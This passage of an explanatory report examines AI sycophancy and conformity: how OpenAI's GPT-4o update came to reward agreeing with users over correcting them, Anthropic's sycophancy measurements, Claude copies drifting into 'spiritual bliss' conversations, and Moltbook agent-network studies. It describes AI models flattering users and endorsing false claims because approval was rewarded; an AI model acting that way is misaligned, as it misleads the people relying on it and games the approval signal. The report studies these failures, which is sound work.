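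A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user wrongly insists that a fence needs 36 bolts, and the reward is a weighted average of correctness and user approval. Agreeing scores 0 for correctness and 1 for approval, while correcting the user scores 1 and 0.5. If correctness has a weight of 0.6, correcting the user earns 0.8 and agreeing earns 0.4. If one change lowers this weight to 0.5, correcting the user still earns more, 0.75 to 0.50. After three such changes the weight is 0.3, and agreeing earns more, 0.70 to 0.65.

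OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured the same approval that the update had begun to reward, and could hardly show that approval had become a misleading guide. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the favourable numbers, a decision it later called wrong.

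Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to consider an early trial for volunteers. It had already said in its first account that it was revising how it used feedback to favour users' long-term satisfaction.

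The diagnosis fits the evidence that people's preferences can reward agreement, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. The two accounts describe no experiment that removed one change at a time and give no figure for how often the model was sycophantic. The model was also agreeing with users rather than with copies of itself. The weakness in the testing is still relevant to training on dialogue, because majority rewards can hide a decline in the same way.

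In May 2026, Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quoted Anthropic's measurement of how often Claude was sycophantic in conversations where people asked it for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked, for example, whether Claude held its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These subjects seldom have an answer that anyone can check, so the figures don't show how often Claude endorsed something false. They also don't show which part of training was responsible.

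### Copies of Claude with nothing to do

Anthropic has also let copies of its models talk to each other without a task, and it reports the results in system cards, the documents on testing that accompany its models. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, it connected two copies, gave them a prompt such as "You have complete freedom", and analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They were always warm and enthusiastic, and then thanked each other profusely. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. In one conversation, the copies used a spiral emoji 2,725 times.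 Anthropic, which had not deliberately trained the model to behave this way, calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview in Asterisk, the researcher who set up such conversations recalled being startled that they all followed nearly the same course.

The drift depended on the setting. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after discussing philosophy and thanking each other but before the spiritual phase. In automated safety tests, where Claude Opus 4 had a specific task or role, it reached the spiritual phase within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations.

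Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares several generations of models, again using 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The copies still drifted, but toward different things.

| Model | Most common topic | A frequent ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Celebratory affirmations and symbols (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange was a performance (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
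| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about failing to end the conversation (55%) |

The spiritual ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Anthropic gives no cause, and successive models differ in too many ways to guess at one. Still, its disappearance shows that conversations between copies don't have to end in mutual celebration.

Copies of Mythos Preview often began by asking each other for unrehearsed answers. In one published conversation, they questioned whether their professed uncertainty was sincere, wrote a sonnet about it together, and then kept replying to each other's goodbyes. In some conversations, the copies started with a small task they had invented but dropped it within a few turns.

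One possible explanation is that copies amplify a leaning they share. If each message is slightly warmer than the one it answers, the warmth compounds. For example, a 10% rise per message would roughly double the warmth over seven messages and multiply it by 17 over thirty. Warmth has no numerical scale like this, but compounding is consistent with the contrast between the conversations that ended early and those that ran for the full 30 turns.

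A conversation can also escalate without a second copy. When a user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", the model typically invented stories and made them more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". The user had not praised or agreed with anything, so some of the drift between copies may come from long conversations in which nobody introduces anything new.

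Results from Claude Opus 4.1 also suggest that a model behaves differently in conversation when it has a task. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports 1,160 simulated conversations between Opus 4.1 and an auditor built on Claude Opus 4, each 24 to 64 turns long. Most put Opus 4.1 in extreme scenarios, such as requests for help with weapons. Spiritual declarations were rare in these conversations, whereas nearly a third of Opus 4.1's free conversations with its own copies ended in celebratory affirmations. Because the auditor was built on a closely related model, the difference probably comes more from the scenarios than from the conversation partner. Developers who test a model only on set tasks could miss how its copies behave when they talk freely.

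These conversations are weak evidence of conformity. They contained no questions with right answers, so neither copy could abandon a correct answer to agree with the other. Two copies with the same weights would also tend to raise the same subjects even if neither influenced the other. Pairing Claude with a different model could help separate influence from similarity. To test whether the drift affects accuracy, an experimenter could have one copy make the false claim that the fence needs 36 bolts, early in some conversations and after many turns of mutual praise in others. If the partner corrected the later claims less often, the warmth would have made it less critical. The published conversations also involve only Claude models, so we can't tell from them whether other models drift in the same way.

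People who used Mythos Preview for programming reported that when a subagent (an agent to which the model had assigned part of a job) returned wrong information, the model noticed, worked out why and fixed the cause. Some users found its instructions to subagents dismissive or "shouty". Anthropic does not say how often either behaviour occurred, and a subagent may not be a copy of the same model. Still, the reports are a reason not to assume that copies which affirm each other in idle conversation will approve each other's work.

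### Agents on a social network

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another, opened in late January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that posts on the site did not become more alike over time, which suggests that agents do not always conform when they interact. The average content of posts soon became stable, but individual posts stayed varied, the vocabulary kept changing, and groups of similar posts did not draw closer together.

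The agents took little notice of the community's feedback or of the agents they interacted with, a pattern the study calls "interaction without influence". An agent's topics seemed to depend on its underlying model or initial prompt. No agent or post gained lasting influence. The agents did not agree on which members were influential, and relied on invented references instead.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examines whether the agents' activity is sustained exchange or "templated imitation". The results point either to a thin imitation of human social media or to a form of social behaviour very unlike human conversation. Such imitation could make posts look alike even if no agent had affected another, because the models have all learned from human writing. Similar posts therefore don't prove conformity, just as similar first answers in a debate don't.

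Differences in the task may explain why copies readily adopted their peers' answers in experiments but agents on Moltbook did not influence each other. A debate prompt has an agent answer the same question again, whereas an agent on a social network can read a post and go on writing about something else.

The studies also measure different things. An agent might accept a false claim in one thread and keep posting about its usual subjects, and a measure of its overall content would barely change. The Moltbook results suggest that contact alone does not make agents alike, at least when they start with different prompts or models, but they don't show that agents resist wrong answers.

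It is also hard to know which behaviour on Moltbook came from the agents. The person who runs an agent can tell it what to post, so an apparent consensus may be one person's campaign, and an agent that ignores its peers may be following instructions to stick to a subject. Outsiders may also have interfered. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz about an exposed Moltbook database with millions of API keys, the credentials that programs use to identify themselves. Wiz called Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". Another study of the site, *MoltNet* (2026), cites *The Moltbook Illusion*, a paper about separating human influence from the agents' own behaviour.

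Software that recognises human writing would solve only part of this problem. Anthropic found that more capable Claude models were better at telling real users' messages from imitations written by a model. This ability might expose a person posing as an agent, but not a person who told an agent what to write, because the agent would still have written the post.

### What developers disclose about their training data

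OpenAI and Anthropic say they train on text written by models. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says its supervised fine-tuning uses ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". The training data for Mythos Preview included "synthetic data generated by other models", alongside public web pages and other datasets. Anthropic uses the same phrase in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and in the cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

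These descriptions do not specify whether any of the text came from conversations among several agents. "Other models" could include earlier versions of Claude, and "synthetic data" could mean anything from single answers to whole debates. The statements are therefore not evidence for or against either company training on dialogues among copies. The three later system cards cover tests of several agents working together, but a team's performance is not evidence of how its members learned to cooperate. None of the three has a section on free conversations between copies.

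If a developer did train a model to imitate its own free conversations, the choice of excerpts would matter a lot. Claude Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, compared with 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Claude Opus 4.5. A model trained on full Opus 4.1 transcripts would therefore learn to continue the drift, while the opening turns contain much less of it.
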